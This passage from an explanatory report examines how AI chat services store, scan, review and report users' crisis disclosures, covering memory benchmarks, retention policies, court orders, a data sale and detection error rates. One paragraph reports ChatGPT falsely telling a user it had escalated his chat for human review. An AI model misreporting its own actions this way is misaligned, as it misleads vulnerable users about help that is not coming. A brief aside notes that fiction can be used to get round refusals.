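The measure is harsh because revealing a fact even once counts as a violation. If a model has a probability *p* of revealing a fact in one draft, the probability that it does so at least once in *n* drafts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 5% risk per draft becomes about 23% over five drafts. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. The measure seems fair because someone who uses an assistant every day for a year also gives it many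 chances to reveal a fact.

The results by recipient are mildly reassuring for the job letter. When GPT-5 explained a drop in productivity to a performance review committee, it revealed none of the mental health facts that it should have withheld. It did worse when writing to a crisis counsellor. It included only 27% of the mental health facts that the counsellor needed, and it revealed 15% of the financial facts that the counsellor didn't need.

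Models tend to leak facts that are closely related to the task. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of AI systems that serve several users, also found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol had much more trouble withholding inappropriate details that looked relevant than plainly unrelated ones, even under a strict privacy instruction. An ordinary job application may therefore be fairly safe, but a letter explaining a three-month gap in employment is riskier because the suicidal episode is the reason for the gap.

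Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether memories distort a model's answers to the user. They wrote 200 questions and paired each with memories from unrelated parts of the user's life. A model failed a question if any of its three answers used a memory inappropriately. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. GPT-5.2 failed on 4% of the questions, Claude Opus 4.5 on 18% and Gemini 3 Pro on 59.5%. The researchers had searched for questions likely to cause failures, so these rates are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often this happens in everyday use.

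GPT-5.2's restraint also led it to overlook useful memories. On 100 other questions where a memory would have helped, it missed some or all of the relevant ones 23% of the time, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Filtering memories before they reach the model had the same drawback. The strictest filter cut inappropriate use from 50% to zero but raised failures to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%.

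Training can make an assistant better or worse at protecting private details. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a method that kept a small Qwen model's violations on the CIMemories benchmark below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the original model. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training for helpfulness can make a model volunteer private facts, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Companies should therefore repeat privacy tests after training an assistant to be more helpful.

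CIMemories has weaknesses as a benchmark. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) did not use it for its main experiments because many of the facts make sense only alongside others and a large share of the labels are missing. Some are missing because Mireshghallah and colleagues deliberately left out every case on which their three imagined judges disagreed. On their averages, that removes more than a third of the facts for a typical message. People disagree about questions such as whether to tell a close friend about a suicidal episode, so the benchmark is least informative about some of the most important decisions here.

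### Ways to store a crisis

A company that wants some of the benefit of remembering has several options, and it can combine them:

| Option | What it prevents | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Never store the disclosure | Its return in a letter, a search or a shared screen | Warning signs across chats, and the user's chance to pick up where they left off |
| Ask first | Storage that the user didn't want | Everyone who ignores the question or is in no state to answer it |
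| Store it with an expiry date | An old episode following the user for years | Anything that still matters after that date |
| Store a safety note without identifying details | Leaks of an address or a name from memory | The link between a later request and the same person or place |
| Keep safety context apart from personalisation | Use of the crisis in ordinary tasks | Much of the user's ability to see and correct it |

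For case A under "ask first", the entry might read:

> On 3 December, the user was thinking of suicide. They live at Flat 3, 14 Mill Lane. They want to be able to talk about this again without explaining it from the start.

A saved memory of the crisis helps if the user comes back to talk about it. But the model also has access to that memory when it writes a job letter for them, and anyone who opens the memory page can read it. The user agreed to save it, but perhaps when they were too distressed to weigh the decision. It would be kinder to ask once the danger has passed. Claude's current setting doesn't allow for that, because it saves nothing the user said before switching it on, so they would have to tell the story again.

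A safety note without identifying details, with an expiry date added, might read:

> In early December, the user reported current suicidal thoughts. It is unknown whether they had a plan. The assistant should use this note only if a later chat suggests danger, and should delete it after 30 days.

The job letter is now safe as long as the software obeys the instruction to use the note only if a later chat suggests danger. The note no longer includes the address, so it can't help anyone find the user if they return after an overdose and stop replying, although the company's log may still contain the address. The note is no use on day 31. If the software had written "no plan" because nobody asked about one, a later model could take that as reassurance.

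In case A, the assistant should probably store the second entry by default, keep it apart from personalisation, and make the first available to users who ask for it later. In case C, the assistant should never store the address. An expiry date wouldn't help, because the partner is probably searching hardest in the first few weeks. Jarin and colleagues suggest a password or PIN for the riskiest memories, but a partner who controls the user's phone may well know the PIN. Asking first would display "Shall I remember your new address?" on a screen the partner may see.

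Removing identifying details has the greatest downside in Case B. With only a note that the user "threatened to shoot someone", the model can't tell that a later question about a shop's closing time is about the threatened person's workplace. A useful note probably has to include the name or workplace of someone who never agreed to be in the company's records. Keeping such a note is easier to defend if it is separate from ordinary memory, expires soon and is used only to prevent the shooting.

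## What the company stores and who can read it

If the assistant keeps no memory of the new address in case C, it won't bring the address up again, but the company's log can still contain it. Staff, hackers, courts, police or a buyer of the company may be able to read that log, sometimes years after the crisis and for unrelated reasons.

### What a log contains

A log holds both sides of the conversation, along with any files the user uploaded. The company also keeps account data such as a name, an email address and, for subscribers, payment details. It usually records the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and gives its rough location. In case C, the company could work out which town the user has moved to even if the user never typed the address. If a user gives no address, as in case A, a billing address may be the only clue to where they live.

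Automated systems add flags and scores. Character.AI, a companion service where users talk to invented characters, assigns risk scores to flagged users, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). Such a score can amount to a guess about the user's mental health. The user never wrote it and probably doesn't know it exists.

A company can still have a copy of a chat that the user and the assistant can no longer see. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI removes a deleted chat from the account immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. It makes exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for chats it has already de-identified and unlinked from the account. Archiving a chat doesn't shorten the time OpenAI keeps it. Deleting a chat also doesn't delete files the user saved separately,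 so someone in case C who saved a court order against their partner has to delete both the chat and the file.

### How long the companies keep chats

The retention periods below for OpenAI and Anthropic come from the companies' help pages, including Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* Those for Google and Meta come from *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which studied the policies in place in May 2025, so these periods may be out of date. For Character.AI, TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports only that the company stores every exchange on its servers. A dash means that these sources do not give the period.

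| Company | Ordinary chats | Deleted chats | Flagged chats | Chats used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days, with security and legal exceptions | No fixed period; the security exception may apply | No fixed period for de-identified chats |
| Anthropic | As long as reasonably necessary, or until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days, with legal and safety exceptions | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
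| Google | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 or 36 months | – | – | 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read, detached from the account |
| Meta | As long as Meta considers necessary | – | – | – |
| Character.AI | – | – | – | – |

Anthropic's two-year period applies when its automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy. A threat to shoot someone, as in case B, would presumably count, but confiding suicidal thoughts probably breaks no rule, so the ordinary periods would apply. Keeping the score for seven years and the text for only two is harder to defend. If the threat was dialogue for a screenplay, the score could remain for five years after the text was deleted, and nobody could check it against what the user wrote.

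King and colleagues hand-coded 28 documents from six American developers, using California's privacy law as their main standard. Six of the documents were OpenAI's, because companies often put important details in help pages rather than in the main privacy policy. Their summary table lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but they conclude in the text that all six developers appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations and quality checks. The broader finding matters more for crisis disclosures, because those are the chats a safety team has the most reason to keep.

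None of the policies explained how the developer stores chats or made clear when, if ever, it separates them from the user's identity. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and addresses from users' chats before training on them. King and colleagues studied policy documents, not the systems, and acknowledge that other companies may do this without mentioning it. But a user who wants to know what happens to an address typed during a crisis can check only those documents.

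### What users believe

Of the 21 chatbot users Kwesi and colleagues interviewed, 13 said they never read privacy policies, and 17 had only vague ideas of how companies store or use what they write. Seven expected the same legal protection as in therapy, under rules such as HIPAA. That American law binds certain healthcare providers and the businesses that work for them, but it doesn't cover most chatbot companies.

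Ten of the interviewees protected their privacy, mostly by leaving out names and dates or by presenting their troubles as a fictional character's. This is sensible, but it makes a real crisis look like fiction, which a safety system may well ignore. Nine wanted the chatbot to notice when a conversation turned to mental health and offer a privacy prompt or a temporary chat. One of them said that "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN". She also suggested offering to delete the conversation afterwards, which seems the better time to ask.

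A larger survey, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), found more scepticism among 300 American ChatGPT users. Their average agreement that their chats would stay private was 40 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Most (82%) rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, but about 27% had nevertheless used ChatGPT for mental health support. Answers about privacy varied widely, so a fair number of users evidently did expect it, and the two studies are compatible.

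Tran and colleagues also showed each person 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations, varying the recipient, purpose, country and safeguards. There was no detectable difference in how appropriate people found sharing the chats with a hospital or with an insurer. They rated the sharing as more appropriate when the scenario included a request for consent, anonymisation or the removal of identifying details.

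The rise was small, though. In the researchers' statistical model, all three safeguards together add about 7.5 points out of 100. Even with all three, sharing every chat with an American hospital to improve users' experience of AI scores about 41, which is still on the disapproving side. None of the scenarios involved sending help to somebody in danger, so we can't tell from the survey how users would feel about that.

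### Training, staff and leaks

All six developers that King and colleagues studied appear to train on consumers' chats by default, but they usually don't train on business customers' chats unless those customers opt in. Users of Claude can turn training off, but Anthropic can't remove their words from a model it has already trained. The danger to the user in case A is probably slight, because a model is unlikely to memorise an address that appears once in its training data. Training on users' struggles might also help improve the chatbot for other people, and five of Kwesi and colleagues' interviewees liked that idea.

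Human readers are a more immediate risk. According to King and colleagues, contractors who worked on training Meta's AI told reporters that they routinely saw details identifying users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats. Staff who read conversations for safety also see such details, but their reason for reading is connected to the crisis.

Private chats can leak without a skilled hacker. Tran and colleagues describe how WotNot, a chatbot provider, exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs in December 2024 by leaving them in unprotected cloud storage. In August 2025, researchers discovered that Google's search results included ChatGPT conversations that users had accidentally made public when sharing them. Some contained passport numbers and medical records. OpenAI removed the feature that had let search engines find them. If the conversation of the user in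 case C leaked this way, a partner could find the refuge by searching for a name.

### The New York Times case

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, a process called discovery. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it had reproduced their articles. The users whose conversations they sought were not involved in the dispute.

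In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer ChatGPT conversations indefinitely, including deleted ones. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) calls the order a sweeping overreach that conflicted with its promises to users, though OpenAI was a party to the case and had its own reasons to resist. OpenAI stored the data in a separate secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. The obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but in October OpenAI still held some data from April to September. A person who wrote about suicide in June 2025 and deleted the chat the next morning might therefore not have known that the company still had a copy.

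The news organisations also obtained an order for 20 million conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business customers. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that a district judge upheld the order for de-identified logs on 5 January 2026. He found that the magistrate judge who issued it had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the logs' relevance.

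OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the sample is a tiny fraction, but it probably still includes many crises. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking. If that rate held for the sample, and conversations with such messages were about as long as others, at least 10,000 of the 20 million would contain one.

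In March 2026 the magistrate judge told OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also allege that OpenAI had built an internal database of about 78 million de-identified conversations before the lawsuit began (Сизов, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, 2026). Users therefore had reason to worry that OpenAI was keeping too much of their data, even though it was also accused of deleting logs.

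### Requests from governments

Police can also ask for logs, but OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) generally requires a warrant before the company gives American police the content of a conversation, except in emergencies. Police can also ask OpenAI to preserve data for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and can extend this once for another 90 days. If the user deletes the chat in the meantime, OpenAI still keeps the preserved copy.

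OpenAI normally notifies the user before it hands over their data, unless the law forbids notice. In case C, that notice could reach a partner who reads the user's email. The policy lets OpenAI withhold notice if it could cause danger or if someone else has got into the account, but OpenAI would first have to know about the partner.

### Selling the conversations

A company can also pass on stored conversations for commercial reasons. Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress. In January 2022, Politico reported that the nonprofit had been sharing data from those conversations with Loris, a for-profit company it had helped create, which used the data to develop customer service software. Crisis Text Line said it had removed identifying details and that people had agreed to its terms of service. Within days of the report, it stopped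 sharing the data and asked Loris to delete it.

People had written in for help during a crisis, and their data helped to build a commercial product for handling customers. Removing more names would not easily have answered the critics' objection to that use. Someone who is thinking of suicide is also hardly in a state to read terms of service, so their agreement to them is a weak form of consent.

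Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and the planned sale included users' conversations. Each chat would be sold with the user's profile and IP address, and with the risk score of any user the company had flagged. Some users had discussed self-harm and suicidal thoughts with characters presented as therapists. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected in November. Constantin reports that they pointed out the company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The company maintained that the same policy allowed it to transfer the data along with the business.

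Thirty-nine states, the District of Columbia and a Justice Department official had already asked for an ombudsman to advise the court on privacy, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. The company's draft contract then left out all nine conditions that the states had set (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). A bidder called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition signed a contract in mid-November. The contract depended on a court order that would let the chats move without further consent, and the privacy promises to users would end when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The attorneys general said that the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete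 their data.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. That price, which includes the brand, apps and AI models, is less than two dollars per adult account in the United States. The company insists that it is not selling to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the platform and users need their chat histories to continue. It also says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The court plans a hearing on 7 and 8 December, so the sale is not yet final.

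Leaving out the under-18s is an improvement, since the attorneys general had counted more than 2.1 million accounts belonging to minors. It presumably won't help a teenager who signed up with a false age. The company's argument about continuity is also fair, because losing a companion's whole history could upset someone who depends on it. But users can keep their histories without the new owner receiving a list of who was once at risk of suicide. The company could delete old risk scores before the sale and ask people whether they want their chats to move. The court could make the buyer keep the old privacy promises.

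### Deleting early or keeping the evidence

Deleting chats early protects users because a thief, a court or a buyer can't read a chat that no longer exists. It protects them even in situations that nobody at the company foresaw.

Deleting chats can also destroy evidence that users need. If a reviewer mistakes the screenplay in case B for a threat and suspends the account, the writer needs the full conversation to appeal. The user in case C may want to show a court what they wrote after each assault. A violent partner who gets into the account can delete that record, and OpenAI says its support staff cannot restore a deleted chat. Families who sue over a suicide also depend heavily on the logs.

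Safety teams and auditors have their own reasons to keep conversations. OpenAI suspended the Tumbler Ridge account about eight months before the killings. If a company deleted the conversations from an account like that after 30 days, nobody could later examine whether the company was right not to notify the police.

An auditor also has to read chats that the software did not flag, to find the dangers it missed. If one in 2,000 of these chats showed a serious danger, the auditor would have to read 10,000 to find about five. Nearly all the others would come from people who gave the company no safety reason to keep their chats.

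### Partial answers

Redaction, which means removing identifying details, works well for phone numbers and badly for life stories. Suppose the user in case A had written this, and the company had taken out the address:

> I'm at [address removed]. I'm the only vet on the island and everyone here knows what happened to my son.

Anyone on the island would know who wrote it. This is why King and colleagues doubt that a company can fully anonymise chats. Redacted chats, like safety notes without names or addresses, are also no help in finding anyone. Heavier redaction can make the record useless for other purposes as well. According to Сизов, the news organisations allege that OpenAI cut so much from the sample of 20 million that it became unusable. It makes more sense to redact the copies used for training and audit, and to keep the original briefly for safety.

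Keeping that original in separate storage, as OpenAI did with the data under the 2025 order, prevents other teams from using it for training or personalisation. But a store containing only crisis disclosures would be an obvious target for a blackmailer, who would no longer have to search through billions of unrelated chats. Such a store needs stronger protection than the ordinary log and should hold as little as possible.

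A company can protect users from curious or careless staff by restricting access to a few people and recording each time they open a conversation. These controls do little against a court order. They may also fail if the company is sold, because the new owner decides who gets access unless the contract or the court limits that choice.

Deleting conversations quickly, with narrow exceptions, probably does the most good. OpenAI's exception for "security or legal obligations" has no end date, so users can't tell how long the company will keep a deleted chat. Anthropic at least sets a limit of two years for flagged text. A better rule would keep the text and the score together until the appeal deadline, then delete both. Staff who wanted to keep a conversation longer would have to record a reason and a new end date.

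A court can order a company to keep conversations it has promised to delete within 30 days, so the company should say this beside the delete button. The 2025 order didn't affect business customers who used OpenAI's zero data retention service, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations. Offering that service to everyone would keep the address in case C out of the log, but a reviewer who wanted to help the user in case A would have no conversation to read.

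## How dangerous conversations are detected and reviewed

A company can act on a stored conversation only if somebody notices it. Staff can read only a tiny fraction of what users write, so software selects which conversations they review.

### OpenAI's pipeline

In April 2026 OpenAI described how it looks for users who may be planning violence. Automated systems analyze what people write and how they behave on the service. A classifier typically scores a piece of text, and the company decides how high the score must be to flag it. A low threshold catches more real threats, but it also flags more harmless text, such as screenplays. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, are better at judging a message in light of earlier ones, but they cost more to run. It would make sense to run a cheap classifier on everything and a reasoning model on whatever it flags, although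 OpenAI hasn't said that it does this.

Blocklists and hash-matching detect only material that someone has already listed. They work for known images of child abuse, which people copy and share. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026. A threat to shoot a neighbour is usually a new sentence, so these methods would miss it.

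Reviewers then read the flagged conversation in context and can refer it for deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for a limited number of cases. Investigators rate the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Users who lose their accounts can appeal.

Suppose the user in case B writes, "I'm going to shoot Daniel when he locks up tonight." If the user was earlier discussing the second act of a script and Daniel's motivation, a reviewer can close the case in a minute. If the user was complaining about a former manager and asking where to buy ammunition, the case should go to an investigator. The threat is harder to judge when it is the first message in a new chat.

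ChatGPT can't trigger a human review or see the system that flags conversations, according to Steven Adler's account in Futurism. Adler, a researcher who spent four years at OpenAI, analysed the chats of a man whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged. When the man realised what had happened, ChatGPT told him it had marked the conversation "for human review as a high-severity incident". Fortune (2025) reports that this was untrue.

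### What Anthropic, Google and Meta disclose

Cheon and colleagues compared 27 public documents from six American companies in October 2026. Only OpenAI described the whole process, from detecting a dangerous conversation to reporting it to the police. The table shows their findings for four of the companies.

| Company | Automated detection of danger | Human reading | Does a person decide before police are told? |
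|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Several kinds of tool, named | Trained staff, then investigators | Yes |
| Anthropic | No link to referral described | No link to referral described | Not stated |
| Google | No link to referral described | Reviewers may read chats, for purposes not tied to referral | Not stated |
| Meta | Systems that look for harmful conduct | Review "may be automated or manual (human)" | Not stated |

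Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) cites a Florida arrest report that says Anthropic's automated system flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office, a human reviewed them, and the police were then contacted. Anthropic had not confirmed the case at that point. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the company passed on the chat. Anthropic therefore seems to have a process much like OpenAI's, but its users could more easily learn about it from a news story than from its policies.

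Meta is more specific about teenagers. It built a separate AI system to find chats in which a teenager refers to self-harm, even subtly, and says staff will check every flagged chat before an alert goes to a parent. When the teenager's intent is unclear, Meta prefers to send the alert. For violence towards others, Meta's terms state only that it may contact the police "based on our assessment", and Meta doesn't specify there who makes that assessment.

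Cheon and colleagues studied what the companies publish, which may differ from what they do, so a company that doesn't mention reviewers may still have them.

### What outsiders don't know about the reviewers

OpenAI says it trains reviewers on its policies, limits their access to user information, has them work in secure systems and binds them to confidentiality. Its description doesn't cover how long the training takes, whether any of the first reviewers have clinical experience, or which languages they read. It also doesn't cover whether they can see the name and billing address on the user's account, which could help in case A if the user typed half an address and stopped.

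The team's size is also unclear. OpenAI called it "a small team" in an August 2025 statement that Al-Sibai quotes, and Pulitzer Center similarly describes a tiny group that can't keep up. Reviewers with a long backlog presumably read less of each case, so staffing affects the error rate as well as the delay.

Outsiders can't check that error rate. Cheon and colleagues cite a legal analysis which found that companies largely don't disclose how many referrals they make to police or how often those referrals are mistaken. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report may help, but Rijo points out that the company hasn't listed the figures it will contain. Evidence of missed cases comes mostly from outside the companies. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers one such report. When an alert doesn't arrive, a parent can't tell whether the detector missed the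 message, a reviewer dismissed it or the notice wasn't delivered.

People also read ChatGPT conversations to improve the models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents that show staff or contractors reading users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal. Someone whose job does not include looking for people in danger could therefore read a crisis disclosure.

### Why most flags for rare threats would be wrong

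Very few users intend serious violence, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who don't. Three quantities determine how often it is right. Prevalence, *p*, is the share of users who are real cases. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real cases that the detector flags. Specificity, *c*, is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are real, equals

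*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

The numerator represents the real cases that the detector catches, and the other term in the denominator represents the false alarms.

The figures in this example are assumptions, not measurements of ChatGPT. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, intends serious violence. Its detector flags 90% of those people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers confirm 80% of the real cases they see and clear 99% of the false alarms.

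| Stage | Real cases | False cases | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 1,080 | About 1.2 million | 0.09% |
| After human review | 864 | About 12,000 | 6.7% |

The detector wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless users, but there are more than a billion of them. For half its flags to be correct before any review, it would need to wrongly flag fewer than one in a million. The two stages together also miss 336 of the 1,200 people who intend violence.

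The second row assumes that reviewers are equally likely to judge a real case correctly whether or not the detector flagged it, and likewise for a false case. This is probably too optimistic, because the harmless conversations that a classifier wrongly flags are the ones that look most like threats, and they may well fool a tired reviewer too. If reviewers cleared 90% of the false cases instead of 99%, about 120,000 would remain and only 0.7% of the surviving cases would be real. Reviewers could do better than assumed on the real cases, though, since a threat explicit enough for software to catch is probably easier for a person to recognise.

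The workload is also a problem. At five minutes a case, reviewing 1.2 million flags a week would take 100,000 hours, or the full-time work of 2,500 people.

OpenAI reported just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 15 a week, far fewer than the nearly 13,000 cases left after review in the example. OpenAI may set much stricter thresholds than the example does, or people who intend violence may rarely say so to ChatGPT. The count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Stricter thresholds would spare many innocent people a visit from the police, but would probably lead to more missed attacks.

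A much larger share of the same detector's flags would be correct for suicide risk, because that risk is much more common. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users, about 57% of flags would be correct before human review. For possible psychosis or mania, at 0.07%, about 39% would be correct. It is reasonable to show a helpline banner based on flags that accurate.

### How accurate real detectors and predictions are

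The large AI companies don't appear to have published the sensitivity and specificity of the detectors they run on real conversations. One of the clearer public results is for a filter made by Verily, a health technology company. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset for Identifying Mental Health Crises in Text-Based Conversations* (Nelson, Wong et al., 2025) reports that the filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2% on 1,800 simulated messages labelled by clinicians. On 794 messages from a dataset compiled by the chipmaker NVIDIA, sensitivity barely changed but specificity fell to 85.9%.

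That fall in specificity multiplies the false alarms by almost 18. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking. If the same share were real crises, about 6% of the filter's flags would be correct at the higher specificity and about 0.3% at the lower one. A company that tests a detector only on messages written for the test could badly underestimate how many harmless users it will flag.

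These scores also show only how often software agrees with clinicians about what a message contains. A reviewer wants to know whether the person will act on it, which is harder to predict. Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017) pooled 365 studies from five decades in *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* and found that the known risk factors predicted little better than chance, and that the predictions hadn't improved over that time.

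Statistical models for predicting suicide have the same arithmetic problem as the invented detector. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 models. Most separated higher-risk from lower-risk people fairly well overall, but in most of those that predicted death by suicide, no more than about 1% of the people flagged died that way. *Machine Learning Algorithms and Their Predictive Accuracy for Suicide and Self-Harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) judged newer methods too inaccurate for screening or for deciding whom to treat first. British clinical guidance has told staff since 2022 not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who gets care.

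Chat logs may predict danger somewhat better than medical records, because a plan typed out tonight is much fresher evidence than a diagnosis from three years ago. This would be hard to prove, because a company seldom finds out what a flagged user did next. If somebody intervened and nothing happened, the company can't tell whether the intervention prevented a death or the flag was a false alarm.

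### Fiction, jokes, venting and intrusive thoughts

Fazl Barez, who researches AI safety at Oxford, doesn't think current models can reliably tell a hypothetical exchange from one that is likely to lead to harm. In Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), he gives the example of a novelist working out a murder plot, whom a system would flag if its threshold were too low.

A real threat can use the same words as fiction, a joke or venting. "I'm going to kill him on Friday" could be a line of dialogue, or an office worker's complaint about a manager who has moved a deadline. Someone who is venting may be sincerely angry but have no intention of acting on what they say. A joke depends on what the speaker expects the listener to know, and a reviewer who reads it later doesn't know it. After Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police over alleged threats to its chief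 executive, the man said he had been joking.

False alarms are perhaps cruellest for people with intrusive thoughts. A parent with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be horrified by an unwanted image of stabbing their own child. They may describe the knife and the room and give the child's name while begging to know whether they are dangerous. A detector that looks for a target and a weapon would find both, and it might rank this parent above a man who is planning an attack but has asked only for a bus timetable.

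Software that ignored anything resembling fiction would miss some real cases. Some of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed had presented their own troubles as a character's, and a would-be attacker can use a story to get round a model's refusals. In a long role-play, the assistant writes half of the violent lines, so the software must identify who introduced the violence before it scores the user.

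### What threat assessment professionals look for

People who assess threats for police forces, schools and the bodyguards of public figures distinguish between making a threat and posing one. Fein and Vossekuil (1999), in *Assassination in the United States*, studied 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or nearly done so. Fewer than a tenth had directly threatened the target or told the police beforehand. A detector that looked for explicit threats would have missed most of them and flagged many angry people who never attacked anyone.

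Assessors instead look for signs that someone is moving from a grievance towards an attack. In *The Role of Warning Behaviors in Threat Assessment*, Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012) list eight kinds of warning behaviour, including planning and preparation, a growing fixation on one person, identification with earlier attackers, and language suggesting that violence is the only option left. In case B, an assessor could learn more from the question about when a shop closes than from the threat itself, because the question shows the user working out when to find the person there.

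An assessor can also interview the person, talk to relatives, find out whether there is a gun in the house and ask what has stopped the person so far. If a user writes "I've still got my dad's rifle", a reviewer at an AI company can't find out whether the rifle exists.

Chat logs contain a record of preparation as it happens, which assessors badly want. Would-be attackers often tell somebody. In a study of 37 American school attacks that the Secret Service and the Department of Education published in 2002, at least one other person, usually a friend or classmate, knew of the idea or plan in about four-fifths of the cases. Attackers may now tell a chatbot some of what they would once have told a friend. OpenAI's structured criteria may already draw on assessors' practice, but OpenAI hasn't published them, so nobody outside can tell whether its investigators rate behaviour or mainly words.

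### Is the scanning itself a harm?

Assessing threats better by looking at behaviour over weeks means storing more conversations and reading more of each, which strengthens the main objection to scanning. Al-Sibai described people as incensed when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report some to the police. heise online asked OpenAI whether it scanned every conversation, including those of paying subscribers who had opted out of training, but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*.

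The objection is that scanning does damage even if the company never reports anybody. It treats every user as a possible suspect, and people who expect a stranger to read their words may stop writing them. Cheon and colleagues cite a similar effect after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance in 2013. Views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, and people made fewer searches that they thought might attract official attention. Cheon and colleagues acknowledge that this is only an analogy, since it concerns governments and not chatbots.

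A company that has built software to find people planning shootings could also use it to detect drug use or political protest by changing the instructions, and a government could demand that it do so. Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer quoted by Dominican Republic Post, thinks that forcing companies to build surveillance systems is "probably a bridge too far", though she finds the fear of mass killings hard to dismiss.

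The argument for review is that someone has to read a threat before anyone can act on it. The person named in case B never agreed to bear the risk of the conversation staying private. The company's computers already process every message to answer it, so running a classifier on the same text doesn't show it to anyone new. Cheon and colleagues accept detection and review to prevent abuse, as long as the company discloses the scope and standards of both.

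This reply is more convincing when software reads the conversations than when people do. In the worked example, reviewers read the conversations of about 1,100 harmless users for every real case. Some of those users will have written about an affair, an abortion or a crime committed against them, and they will never know that someone read it. Whether that loss of privacy is justified depends on how many attacks the reading prevents, and the companies haven't supplied that figure. More scanning also can't fix a wrong decision made after an account is flagged. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the software had flagged the account and staff had reviewed it months before the killings.

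Scanning also misses people who take precautions. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose files are public, and run it at home, where no company monitors the conversations. The users whom scanning does reach will include many who are impulsive or distressed, or who never read the policy. That is some reason to scan, since early intervention may help them most, and a strong reason not to treat a flag as proof of anything.

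The most defensible approach seems to be for software to flag only threats to life and for human reviewers to read the flagged conversations in steps. A reviewer could first see the flagged passage with names hidden, and open the rest only if the passage didn't show whether a life was at risk. This would protect the privacy of many people flagged by mistake, but it would do little for the privacy of the screenwriter in case B, because the reviewer would need to read enough of the script to recognise it as one.

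## When companies tell the police about a threat to others

If the reviewer in case B decides that the user isn't writing a screenplay, they can ban the account in a few seconds. Telling the police is a much bigger step, and each company has its own standard for it. Whether a company reports the user depends a good deal on a few words in that standard, such as "imminent", "credible" and "good faith".

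### The published standards

OpenAI has the most specific standard. It notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The harm must be both soon and likely, so on a strict reading OpenAI could decline to report someone who is very likely to shoot a neighbour next spring.

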